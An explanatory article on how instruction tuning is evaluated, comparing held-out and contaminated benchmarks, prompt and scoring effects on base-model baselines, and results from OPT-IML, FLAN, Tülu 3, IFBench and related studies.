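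| Task | In tuning? | OPT, zero-shot / five-shot | OPT-IML, zero-shot / five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | Yes | 34.0 / 50.5 | 85.3 / 84.0 |
| DART | No | 22.5 / 48.7 | 44.1 / 49.8 |
| MultiWoZ | No | 12.1 / 79.9 | 3.6 / 59.0 |

On Spider, the tuned model was far ahead in both settings. On DART, five solved examples almost closed the gap, as one would expect if tuning had mainly taught the model what kind of output the prompt called for. On MultiWoZ, scores fell after tuning. The 30-billion-parameter model lost even more than the larger one, dropping from 87.6 to 40.0 five-shot. Iyer and colleagues do not explain the loss. In other experiments, they found that certain additions to the tuning data made models worse at keeping to a required output format, and something similar may have happened here.

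FLAN's results suggested that instruction tuning normally made small models worse at unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes and tested them on held-out task clusters. The models with 68 and 137 billion parameters improved substantially, while those with 8 billion or fewer got worse. They tentatively attributed this to the roughly 40 training tasks using up a small model's capacity.

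Iyer and colleagues disagreed because both of their larger models gained more than 20 points zero-shot on the FLAN tasks. But the two results are compatible, since the smaller of those models has 30 billion parameters and Wei and colleagues tested nothing between 8 and 68 billion. OPT-IML's 1.3-billion-parameter version is a better test of the claim. Tuning raised its average on 14 standard datasets from 54.4 to 56.9 zero-shot and barely changed it with 32 examples (54.3 before tuning and 54.0 after). The gain was small at best, but tuning did not cause the harm we would expect from FLAN's results.

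Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence against a size threshold. After tuning on 757 tasks, T5-large, which has under a billion parameters, scored 48.0 on their unseen tasks, while untuned T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 30.2. This also casts doubt on the capacity explanation, since T5-large trained on far more tasks than the FLAN models did. The choice of test may matter more. FLAN's held-out clusters included commonsense tasks that ask for the end of a sentence or story, a format that suits a pretrained model well. Even at full size, FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks of this kind. Untuned T5 did so poorly on Wang and colleagues' tasks that tuning could hardly lower its score.

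### Benchmarks that developers kept out of sight

By 2024 most developers continued training after instruction tuning. Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, starts from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 and goes through three main stages. The first is supervised finetuning (SFT), another name for instruction tuning. The second is preference tuning, which uses a method called DPO to train the model to favour the better of two answers. The third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model only if a program confirms that its answer is correct.

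In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) divided their benchmarks into two groups. They used scores on the development benchmarks to choose data and training methods, and didn't look at scores on the "unseen" benchmarks during development. They also removed training data that overlapped with their evaluations. Each unseen benchmark covers a skill that the development group also covers. The table shows one development benchmark and one unseen benchmark for each skill, with the 8-billion-parameter model's scores after SFT and at the end of training.

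| Skill | Development benchmark | After SFT → final | Unseen benchmark | After SFT → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | 65.9 → 68.2 | GPQA | 31.9 → 35.7 |
| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard | 67.9 → 66.0 | AGIEval English | 56.2 → 59.3 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 31.5 → 43.7 | DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 → 35.4 |
| Coding | HumanEval | 86.2 → 83.9 | BigCodeBench | 11.5 → 7.4 |
| Following constraints | IFEval | 72.8 → 82.4 | IFEval-OOD | 17.6 → 24.3 |
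| Average | | 64.9 → 68.8 | | 29.9 → 32.4 |

"Unseen" here means that the developers had not seen scores on a benchmark. This differs from "held out" in OPT-IML Bench and from the three levels, which describe what the model trained on. Lambert and colleagues gathered tuning data for every skill in the table, so the unseen benchmarks are cross-dataset tests. MATH is a supervised test for the final model, because the last stage trains on MATH's own training problems. None of the benchmarks is a clear cross-task test.

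The unseen benchmarks are harder, so the two columns of scores can't be compared directly, but the changes are informative. The later stages added about 4 points to the development average and 2.5 to the unseen average. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the unseen average rose slightly more than the development average, by 3.4 points against 2.6. Lambert and colleagues conclude that their training generalises well, which is fair for the averages. They add that the later stages still improved unseen scores in reasoning and coding. At 8 billion parameters this is true only of reasoning, since the BigCodeBench score fell by 4 points. The comparison also starts after SFT, so it doesn't measure what instruction tuning added to Llama.

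The final model gained 12 points on MATH but only 3 on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues attribute some of this gap to format. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and their models had learned to write LaTeX even when the question didn't call for it. This often disrupted their step-by-step work and made the program that extracts final answers fail.

Removing parts of the SFT data showed more clearly which gains carry over to unfamiliar benchmarks. Without the mathematics data, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell 8 points on MATH and 9 on DeepMind Mathematics, so that data had helped about as much on the unfamiliar benchmark as on the familiar one. Without synthetic data written for particular skills, including following precise instructions, its score fell 19 points on IFEval. Its score on IFEval-OOD, which tests the same skill with different instructions,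 went from 17.6 to 18.0, so the large gain from the synthetic data had not carried over.

### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

IFEval tests whether a model obeys constraints that a short program can check, such as using a certain word at least three times. It has 541 prompts but only 25 constraint templates, and many developers generate training data from the same templates. For models trained on that data, IFEval is a supervised test, with new prompts but familiar constraints. IFEval-OOD replaced the constraints with 52 new ones. All the models that Lambert and colleagues compared scored much lower on it, including Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, which got 88.0 on IFEval and 34.5 on IFEval-OOD.

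The institute followed this with a public benchmark, IFBench. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025) wrote 58 constraints that don't appear in IFEval and attached them to 300 unpublished user requests. They also released IFTrain, a separate set of 29 constraints for training. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 on IFBench, while many models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80 on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues take the gap as evidence that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints.

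The gap alone can't establish that, because IFBench is also harder. Its designers chose difficult constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, so a model trained for neither benchmark might also show a gap. Training experiments are better evidence because they show how each score changes when the training data changes. Tülu 3's synthetic data provides one example, and Pyatkin and colleagues report several more.

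In one experiment, models were trained on all 29 IFTrain constraints plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. This comes close to the ideal test described earlier, because it moves constraints into the training data while the test stays the same. IFEval scores were highest when training included all 25, but the number of IFEval constraints had less effect on IFBench scores.

Another experiment kept the constraint templates the same and changed only the numbers in them. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested on limits of 1 to 20. Such a model consistently scored lower than one trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better. So a model can do worse even on constraints that appear to match its training, if the training values covered too narrow a range.

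The training method also affects results. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 on the same prompts with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GRPO beat DPO by 9 points on IFEval but only 3 on IFBench. When they started from the preference-tuned version instead, GRPO led by 10 points on IFEval and 1 on IFBench. Reinforcement learning may still preserve other abilities better than supervised tuning does. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Huan and colleagues that found this on single-turn tasks.

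None of this means that models can't learn to follow unfamiliar constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues took the preference-tuned Tülu 3 model and trained it by reinforcement learning on the constraints from both IFTrain and IFEval:

| Benchmark | Level relative to this training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Supervised | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | Cross-dataset | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Cross-task | 84.3 | 83.2 |
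| MMLU (knowledge) | Cross-task | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | Cross-task | 68.7 | 68.9 |

IFBench counts as a cross-dataset test because its constraints are new but require skills that IFTrain also exercises, such as counting, copying and formatting. The score rose by 19 points, so practice on one set of constraints helped with another, but it didn't help with other kinds of task. The three cross-task scores barely moved or fell slightly, and the score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to general requests, dropped from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues found that the model had started to prioritize the constraint over the request. In one extreme case, it answered a mathematics problem by repeating the required keywords over and over.

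IFEval allows a cross-task test if each type of constraint counts as a category. Pyatkin and colleagues left one type at a time out of training. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score the most, while leaving out letter case or output format made almost no difference. This suggests that models need direct practice on only some types. But the score covers the whole benchmark, so leaving out a type that appears in more prompts will have a larger effect.

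*VerIF* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Its training data had only five types of constraint (length, keyword, format, content and style), but the trained model improved on most of the types in IFEval, including some outside those five. It improved more on the types it was trained on. That is compatible with the findings from IFBench. Training on some constraints improves performance on others, but part of the gain is limited to the familiar ones, so a test that contains only familiar constraints will overstate the general improvement.

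### Later open models

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute's report on its next model family, gives both IFEval and IFBench scores for ten models. Six of the ten appear below.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 93.8 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 86.5 | 37.3 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | 85.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen 3 VL Think 32B | 85.5 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.4 | 31.3 |
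| K2-V2 Instruct 70B | 85.3 | 57.7 |

The last five models are within 1.2 points of one another on IFEval, but their IFBench scores range from 31.3 to 57.7, and the model with the lowest IFEval score has the highest IFBench score. Someone who chose among them by IFEval score would learn almost nothing about how well they handle constraints outside that test.

Olmo's lead on IFBench may partly reflect practice on this kind of constraint, because the institute that developed Olmo also built the benchmark and its companion training set, and trained some versions of Olmo 3 specifically on precise instruction following. That would make IFBench a cross-dataset test for Olmo. For models whose developers haven't published their tuning data, outsiders can't tell what level of test it is. IFBench is also narrow. *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark, classifies all of IFBench's constraints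 as global, meaning that they apply to the whole response rather than to one part of it.

Developers of pretrained models now hold out benchmarks too. *OPEN-1B* (2026) evaluates a small base model using the benchmark split from OLMo 2. Six benchmarks, including MMLU, count as development tests, while AGIEval, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA count as held out. The model had no instruction tuning at this stage, so the three levels don't apply. The split checks the developers' choices, but not very strictly, because MMLU-Pro is an extended version of MMLU.

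Most of these tests give the model new material and a task it was trained on. Familiar material with a new instruction can be harder. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained language models on many classification tasks, each with its own prompt. The training partly carried over to unseen tasks in neighbouring domains. But when the texts came from a training domain and the prompt asked for a completely different classification, the models sometimes failed to follow the prompt. Mixing in general instruction-following data reduced these failures and kept the benefits of the classification training. A benchmark that holds out whole datasets would miss this problem, because a new dataset usually changes the texts along with the instruction.

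## How prompts, answer formats and scoring affect the pretrained baseline

The gain from instruction tuning is the tuned model's score minus the base model's, so anything that lowers the base model's score makes the gain look larger. A badly suited prompt or scoring rule can lower that score by dozens of points. Iyer and colleagues tested OPT and OPT-IML with three sets of prompts, and on some tasks the choice of prompts affected scores more than the tuning.

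### The same tasks with three sets of prompts

The first set is OPT's own, with one prompt per task. These prompts originated with GPT-3 and were produced by prompt engineering, or rewording a prompt until it gets the best score. The other two sets come from PromptSource and FLAN. They have several templates per task, and the score is the average over all of them, good and bad. The table gives accuracy for the 175-billion-parameter model before and after tuning. The first three columns of scores are zero-shot. The last column gives each model's best result on the task from any prompt set, with or without solved examples. All scores come from likelihood scoring, so none of the differences are due to badly formed answers.

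| Task | OPT's prompts | PromptSource | FLAN | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze (choose a story's ending) | 82.9 → 83.3 | 57.0 → 95.0 | – | 86.9 → 95.0 |
| Winogrande (pronoun puzzles) | 73.7 → 73.0 | 50.1 → 56.6 | 57.7 → 62.4 | 77.6 → 74.4 |
| ARC, easy part (science questions) | 67.0 → 70.8 | – | 39.4 → 80.5 | 76.8 → 80.5 |
| RTE (two-way entailment) | 60.3 → 84.8 | 54.0 → 73.4 | 53.8 → 80.9 | 71.0 → 84.8 |
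| CB (three-way entailment) | 46.4 → 69.6 | 38.9 → 56.4 | 8.9 → 75.4 | 70.0 → 84.1 |

On StoryCloze, instruction tuning raised the score by less than half a point with OPT's prompts and by 38 points with PromptSource's. The base model scored 82.9 with OPT's prompts but 57.0 with PromptSource's. Guessing scores 50, so the PromptSource result alone would make the base model look nearly incapable of the task.

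Iyer and colleagues suggest that on such tasks the benefit of tuning may be robustness to the wording of the prompt. That fits Winogrande, where untuned OPT with its own prompt beat the tuned model with any of the three prompt sets. It only partly fits StoryCloze, where the tuned model's 95.0 is well above what either model reached with OPT's prompt. This is probably because PromptSource templates tend to list the alternatives, as the one for COPA does, which lets a model compare the two endings directly. Only the tuned model seems to have been able to use this.

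On RTE, by contrast, tuning added between 19 and 27 points whichever prompts the team used, so a poor choice of prompt can't be the main explanation for the gain.

OPT's prompts favour the base model because they were worded to suit such models. The template averages favour the tuned model because it was trained on other tasks from the same two collections.

### What solved examples supply

With OPT's prompts, tuning raised the zero-shot average over 14 standard tasks from 61.4 to 68.2. With 32 solved examples in the prompt, tuning raised the average only from 69.9 to 70.3. Adding the examples raised the base model's average by 8.5 points and the tuned model's by 2.1.

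Solved examples show a base model which words count as answers, so it is less likely to spread its probability over wordings that the tester doesn't score. They also show how long an answer should be and where it ends, which matters when the model writes the answer itself. But examples convey the task too. A few entailment items show that the question is whether the second sentence follows from the first, not whether it is true. So when examples close a gap, the base model may have lacked the format, an understanding of the task, or both.

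The gap can also shrink because examples hurt the tuned model. Iyer and colleagues left solved examples out of OPT-IML's tuning data, so a prompt full of them differs from what the model was tuned on. On CB, 32 examples raised the base model's score from 46.4 to 70.0 and lowered the tuned model's from 69.6 to 53.6. On RTE, the tuned model still led by 13 points with 32 examples. The average scores are nearly tied because such differences cancel out.

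A single task can decide which model is ahead. At 30 billion parameters and with 32 examples, the tuned model scored 64.4 and the base model 60.5. But the base model scored only 5.7 on CB, and without that task it would have led by about 1 point.

The last column of the table compares each model's best result, which is a rough way to be fair to both. The tuned model scores about 14 points higher on the two entailment tasks (RTE and CB), 8 higher on StoryCloze and 4 higher on ARC, and 3 lower on Winogrande. Taking the best of several results slightly inflates both models' scores, and CB is a very small dataset. But OPT-IML's tuning included no entailment tasks, so the gain on RTE is among the better evidence that tuning did more than make the model easier to prompt.

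### One answer to every question

A model has to be wrong in a systematic way to score as far below chance as OPT did on CB with FLAN's prompts.

The other entailment results suggest how. OPT's 30- and 175-billion-parameter versions got identical zero-shot scores on each of seven three-way entailment sets from FLAN: 8.9 on CB, 32.8 on SNLI, 31.8 on both parts of MNLI, and 33.3, 33.3 and 33.5 on the three rounds of ANLI. Both models probably gave the same answer to every item in a set, which would make the score equal to that label's share of the set. Models of such different sizes would be unlikely to match to the decimal if their answers depended on the sentences. On CB, always answering "neutral" would score 8.9%, because five of the 56 validation items have that label.

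Under likelihood scoring, if the prompt does little to shift the model's probabilities, the model always picks the candidate phrase that was most probable to begin with. Its score then depends on the mix of labels and doesn't measure the model's ability. A model that always chose "contradiction", CB's most common label, would have scored 50. The 66-point gain on CB is therefore measured from an arbitrary baseline. With five examples in the prompt, the base model scored 59.1 and the gain fell to 25 points.

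Giving the same answer to every question can also make a base model look better than it is. In the version of CrowS-Pairs that Iyer and colleagues used, the model has to say whether a sentence illustrates a stereotype. Untuned OPT scored 85.5 at both 30 billion and 175 billion parameters, and tuning lowered the scores to 22.3 and 34.4 respectively. (Their text reports a loss only for the larger model, but their table shows one at both sizes.) If untuned OPT gave the same answer throughout, as the matching scores suggest, then tuning did not remove any skill at this task. The tuned models' scores, both far below 50, are not evidence of skill either.

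### When the model writes the answer

Generation adds further ways to fail. Iyer and colleagues tested OPT on 44 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, where the model writes its own answer and the score is Rouge-L. The averages for the 175-billion-parameter models were:

| Solved examples in the prompt | OPT | OPT-IML | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| Two | 7.7 | 53.6 | 45.9 |
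| Five | 45.2 | 53.0 | 7.8 |

OPT can't have lost the ability to do these tasks after two examples and regained it after five. Iyer and colleagues comment only that generation is much harder than likelihood scoring for untuned models, which doesn't explain the dip because all three rows use generation. Two examples don't usually have this effect either. GPT-3, a base model of the same size, also had two examples when it scored 45.0 in the comparison by Wang and colleagues.

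Something about the layout of the two-example prompt most likely caused OPT's low scores. OPT may have kept writing after it had answered. Rouge-L, as used here, combines the share of the reference that appears in the output with the share of the output that matches the reference. If the reference is one word and the model writes that word followed by 49 others, the first share is 1, the second is 1/50, and the combined score is 2 × (1 × 0.02) / (1 + 0.02), or about 0.04. A correct answer would then score about 4 out of 100, which is close to OPT's two-example scores of 2.2 on entailment and 4.2 on coreference.

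Tuned models can also fail to follow the answer format, which can look like a loss of ability. When Iyer and colleagues made dialogue 0.5% of the tuning mix, zero-shot scores fell from 58.9 to 51.9 on stereotype detection and from 17.2 to 10.4 on word analogies. They read the outputs and found that the model had become worse at following the required format, often a single word or a short phrase. Five-shot scores on the two categories hardly changed, which supports this explanation.

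Iyer and colleagues also traced a loss in five-shot scores to the line breaks between examples. They tuned models on prompts containing solved examples separated by three line breaks. In five-shot tests with the same separator, one of these models scored 67.6 on stereotype detection and 36.5 on word analogies, compared with 79.9 and 55.9 for a model tuned without examples. When they used two line breaks in the test prompts instead, its scores rose to 81.2 and 55.8. There had been no such loss on MMLU, which uses likelihood scoring. Iyer and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to the separator.

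### Matched pairs since 2025

Newer models were trained on far more text than OPT, and their base versions are better at following a pattern in the prompt. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, compared 18 base models with their tuned versions on 21 datasets, always with solved examples in the prompt. Where a dataset allowed several prompts or scoring methods, they kept each model's best result. Under these conditions, the base model scored higher in nine pairs and the tuned model in the other nine. The largest gap was 3.9 points, in favour of the base Llama 2 70B.

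They also tested models between the two. If W_B stands for the base model's parameters and W_I for the tuned model's, the mixture is

W = W_B + λ(W_I − W_B)

with λ between 0 (the base model) and 1 (the tuned one). In 17 of the 18 pairs, some mixture beat both originals, usually by a point or two. Part of that is selection, since they picked the best of nine values of λ on the same benchmark. But no fully tuned model came out on top. The cost appeared in open-ended requests on AlpacaEval 2, where the mixtures that did best on the 21 datasets generally lost between 1 and 17 percentage points of win rate against the fully tuned models. So the stage that makes a model pleasant to instruct can slightly weaken its use of examples.

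Results on factual recall are more mixed. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked models for the areas of 100 places. They sampled each model 8 to 12 times per question, took the most frequent answer, and counted it as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure. They tested the tuned models twice, once through the chat interface and once with the unfinished sentences they gave the base models.

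| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 | 37 | 32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 64 | 64 |
| Mistral Nemo | 71 | 63 | 66 |

The losses persist both when the two models get the same prompt and when each gets the kind of prompt designed for it, so the choice of prompt alone doesn't explain them. They also vary greatly between two generations of Gemma of the same size, which suggests that they depend on the particular tuning recipe. For Gemma 3 27B, the share of questions with a correct answer in at least one sample fell from 95% to 69% after tuning. A dozen samples can show that an answer has become rare but not that the model has lost it, so this drop isn't enough to support Khalil and Mourad's inference that the tuned model forgot facts. The share would also fall if tuning made the samples more alike.

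*ListQA*, the benchmark of factual recall in list form, suggests the opposite. Its base models were given solved examples and already followed the list format moderately well, so tuning improved their formatting only slightly. Yet the quality of their answers, as judged by another language model, rose substantially in all three pairs. If the base models had lacked only the format, their formatting scores should have improved most. However, they received their examples in a minimal chat layout, whereas Khalil and Mourad used natural text. The two results may differ for that reason, or because they cover different facts and models.

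Some tests use no instructions. *UrBLiMP* (Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues, 2025) used 5,696 pairs of Urdu sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often a model gave the grammatical sentence the lower perplexity (a measure that falls as a text becomes more probable). The base versions of Gemma 3 scored higher than the instruction-tuned versions at all four sizes, with 86.7% against 71.5% at 1 billion parameters and 92.4% against 86.8% at 27 billion. The difference was statistically significant at every size but the largest. This test has no answer format, but it still favours the base model because pretraining trains a model to score bare sentences.

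*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* compared the probabilities that models gave to two possible final words in false-belief stories, where a character doesn't know that someone has moved an object. Across 41 models, size predicted accuracy, but instruction tuning was not a significant predictor. The base version of OLMo 2 13B tied with tuned versions for the top score of 74.5%.

Multiple-choice questions suit tuned models better. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested five pairs of base and tuned models on US population statistics, such as how diabetes rates vary with age and income. All the models did poorly, but overall the tuned version matched or beat its base in every pair. On a number of tasks, the base scored zero, the level of an uninformed guess, and the tuned version scored above zero.

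In mathematics, results also depend on the sampling method and the grader. Munjal and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On GSM8K without examples, the base Llama 3 70B beat the tuned version by 33 points. With eight examples the lead shrank to 4 (95.4 against 91.5), so here the tuned model was the one that needed the examples. But base models started each attempt with a different first token, while tuned models used ordinary random sampling, which may produce 20 similar attempts. The team deliberately gave base models the stronger strategy and left an equal comparison to later work, so the 33-point gap can't be attributed to tuning alone.

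The Math-500 results depend on the program used to grade the answers. On the same outputs, the base Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than its tuned version with one grader and 0.8 points higher with another. For Kimi K2, the version that scored higher depended on the grader.

### Chat templates

Most tuned models are trained to use a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Base models have had little or no training on it, so using the template for both models may handicap the base model. Leaving it out may handicap the tuned model.

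In the recall test by Khalil and Mourad, removing the template changed the scores of the tuned models in the table above by at most 5 points, far less than the gap between base and tuned Gemma 3. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) reports a larger effect on a different measure. It tests how well a model's ranking of answers agrees with a reference ranking, using base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5. The tuned model was ahead at every size, both with plain prompts and with the template, but the template greatly increased the margins by which the tuned 3B and 7B models preferred the reference answer. A change of template may therefore alter the size of the gap between two models without changing their order. Neither result covers free-form answers to instructions, where a missing template could plausibly do more harm.

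### Is robustness a real gain?

Most users write a request in their own words and rarely have solved examples or time to try ten wordings. If a base model scores 83 with one carefully built prompt and 57 with ordinary ones, 57 is the relevant score for them. Instruction tuning raised the zero-shot average over PromptSource's templates more than a nearly sixfold increase in size did. OPT-IML with 30 billion parameters scored 48.3, while untuned OPT with 175 billion scored 46.5.

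The ranking changes when the user has good prompts and examples. On the 14 standard tasks, with OPT's prompts and 32 examples, the large base model scored 69.9 and the small tuned model scored 64.4. Someone who is building a system for a single task and has time to refine the prompt might reasonably choose the large base model.

Tuning doesn't make models robust to every change in the prompt. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) compared base and tuned models while varying only the style of the labels on the answer options. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten cases but made accuracy less dependent on label style in only five.

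A gain with ordinary prompts isn't enough to show that tuning teaches a model to do new tasks. The base model must also be tested with prompts that bring out what it can already do. By that standard, the RTE results support the claim and the Winogrande results don't. But nobody can be sure of having found a base model's best prompt, and missing it makes the baseline too low. This is one reason some researchers prefer to train both models on the task before comparing them.

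## How evaluation tasks enter instruction data and change zero-shot scores

A well-chosen prompt can make a comparison fairer to the base model, but it can't remove any advantage the tuned model got from training on the test task. Developers can easily include that task in the instruction data by accident, because they build the data largely from public datasets, and most benchmarks are public datasets.

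### Two kinds of contamination

The entailment dataset RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) can illustrate both kinds. Suppose one test item pairs "The bridge, which opened in 1932, closed for repairs in spring" with "The bridge opened in 1932". The answer is yes. (This item and the next are invented.)

Test-item contamination occurs when the tuning data contains a pair of test sentences and its answer, verbatim or reworded. The model can then recall the answer instead of comparing the sentences. Its score therefore no longer supports the claim that it would do as well on new pairs, which even a supervised test relies on.

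Even if the test pair is absent, the tuning data may contain RTE's training examples, such as "Heavy rain delayed the match" with "The match was cancelled" and the answer no. Li and Flanigan (2024) named this problem in *Task Contamination*. The score is still a fair estimate of how the model handles new RTE pairs, but it can't support the claim that the model judges entailment without having trained on RTE, because the test is supervised even though it looks cross-task.

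Li and Flanigan use "zero-shot" more strictly than most developers do. They require that the model has seen no examples of the task, either in training or in the prompt. They count any example that demonstrates the task as possible contamination, even if it comes from a different dataset. For a model trained on another entailment dataset, RTE would be a cross-dataset test in OPT-IML's terms.

The number of similar questions a model has already seen also matters. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may still have to work out the next question, while the second may need to do little more than complete a familiar pattern.

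Keeping the test set private prevents only test-item contamination. This is the central claim of the classification in *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), which sorts leaks by the safeguard each one gets past. The paper puts task contamination under "temporal" leaks, where the model's training data postdates the event that settles the answer. Task contamination fits better under the paper's "distributional" type, where the items are new but the pattern is familiar, because training on RTE's training pairs doesn't reveal the answer to any test item.

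### Routes into the tuning data

Dataset builders often make several tasks from one source text. Natural Instructions, the forerunner of Super-NaturalInstructions, took the instructions crowdworkers had followed to create existing datasets and divided them into steps. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021) gives the example of Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset that became two tasks, writing a question about a passage and answering one. A model tuned to write Quoref's questions has trained on the passages and questions that the answering task uses, even though the instructions differ and the paper stresses that any two tasks in the collection are distinct.

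A simpler problem is that several collections can contain the same dataset, so a developer who removes SQuAD from one of OPT-IML's source collections will still train on it through the others. Some copies are deliberate, such as T5's version of CNN/DailyMail, which Iyer and colleagues kept for its quality although other collections also had the dataset.

A recast task is harder to spot because its name and format change. QNLI turns SQuAD into an entailment task by pairing a question with a sentence from the passage and counting the pair as entailment if the sentence answers the question. WNLI does the same with pronoun puzzles. In one item, the premise is that the drain is clogged with hair and "it has to be cleaned", and the model must judge whether it follows that the hair has to be cleaned. A model tuned on the original puzzles would be tested on them again under a different task category.

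Developers also add benchmark training splits on purpose. For example, the reasoning collection in OPT-IML Bench includes GSM8K and MATH. Training on these splits is ordinary supervised learning, and it misleads only if someone presents the resulting score as performance on an unfamiliar task. *The Flan Collection* (2023), which describes Google's larger successor to the FLAN data, reports results on eight "held-in" tasks separately from results on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, which were not in the tuning data.

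Synthetic data can contain a task that nobody chose to include. If the model generating the data has learned a benchmark's format, it can write new examples in that format. Alpaca and Vicuna are both tuned from Meta's base model LLaMA, Alpaca on text generated by OpenAI's davinci-003 and Vicuna on conversations with ChatGPT. Li and Flanigan found eight examples of the SST-2 sentiment task in Alpaca's data and 33 entailment examples in Vicuna's. A search for the benchmark's own sentences could easily miss such examples because their wording is new.

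Researchers can leak a task into a model's training data by testing the model on it. Li and Flanigan studied GPT-3 models whose training data OpenAI had collected before the release of FOMC, a dataset of statements about US monetary policy. The later models still did well on FOMC. Its creators had tried out GPT-3 models before publication, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI used those inputs to update its models, though they have no direct evidence of this.

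### OPT-IML-Max and T0++

OPT-IML-Max is the variant tuned on all 1,991 tasks, which strongly affects what its scores mean. T0++ (also written T0pp) is a less extreme case. Its developers added more question-answering datasets and most of the SuperGLUE benchmark to T0's training data. They left out SuperGLUE's two entailment datasets, RTE and CB, so entailment stayed held out. The table shows how the extra tasks change scores on three tests.

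| Test | T0 | T0++ | OPT-IML | OPT-IML-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | Cross-task | Cross-task | Cross-task | Supervised |
| COPA (cause and effect) | Cross-task | Supervised | Cross-task | Supervised |
| ARC (science questions) | Cross-dataset | Supervised | Cross-dataset | Supervised |

Someone who downloads Max and tests it on RTE is therefore running a supervised test, provided that the test items stayed out of the tuning data, but can't tell this from the model's name. Iyer and colleagues took care to avoid this problem in their comparison on PromptSource tasks by using a version of T0 trained without the extra datasets, although they name T0++ as the baseline in the introduction to their results.

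They evaluated Max on three outside benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, RAFT consists of classification tasks, and BIG-Bench Hard collects tasks that earlier models found difficult. These are the scores at 175 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | OPT | OPT-IML-Max | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, zero-shot | 27.3 | 49.1 | 21.8 |
| MMLU, five-shot | 34.2 | 47.1 | 12.9 |
| RAFT, five-shot | 63.2 | 79.3 | 16.1 |
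| BIG-Bench Hard, three-shot | 30.2 | 35.7 | 5.5 |

The zero-shot MMLU gain is measured from a baseline close to the 25% expected from guessing. Including solved examples in the prompt shrinks the gain by about 9 points, to 13, which is still large enough to make the tasks in Max's training data worth checking.

OPT-IML-Max was tuned on a lot of data resembling MMLU. This included ARC, RACE and OpenBookQA, three multiple-choice sets that were held out from OPT-IML. ARC and RACE are taken from school examinations. The reasoning collection added AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

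The collection may also have contained MMLU questions. The Natural Instructions repository, which supplied most of OPT-IML's tasks, has a series called "mmmlu answer generation". Lightrun's *mmmlu tasks improvement*, a copy of a complaint about unclear task definitions, cites the task on business ethics, and Hugging Face's *Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2-4b-r16-task714* is a small add-on model for the one on human sexuality. Both are MMLU subjects. Iyer and colleagues' task counts don't settle whether these tasks were among the 1,991. Their rule against shared sources should have kept the tasks out of OPT-IML's training data, because they tested OPT-IML on MMLU during development. But Max was trained on the entire collection, which seems to include the 324 tasks that were in none of OPT-IML's three splits. If the rule excluded the MMLU tasks from OPT-IML's training, Max may still have been trained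 on them.

Results from the 30-billion-parameter model suggest that such tasks are not the main source of the gain. Untuned OPT of that size scored 24.2 on MMLU zero-shot, and Max scored 46.3. In the development experiments, which held out MMLU, models tuned on the full range of tasks scored between 34 and 43, depending on the settings. Most of the gain therefore appeared without Max's extra tasks. The other 4 to 12 points could come from MMLU questions, from ARC and RACE, or from other changes to the tuning data. The two sets of scores also come from different portions of MMLU.

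When Iyer and colleagues tuned models on 16, 64 and 256 tasks, the zero-shot MMLU score stayed between 25 and 27. Increasing the number from 256 to 1,024 raised it to 38.5 and raised the score on held-out question answering from 36.6 to 64.0. When they added whole categories of tasks instead, the first four, which included question answering, were enough to bring the MMLU score to 38.4, and the other 89 raised it only to 39.3. If instruction tuning had raised MMLU scores by teaching models to follow instructions in general, a wider range of categories should have helped more, so practice at answering questions is a better explanation.

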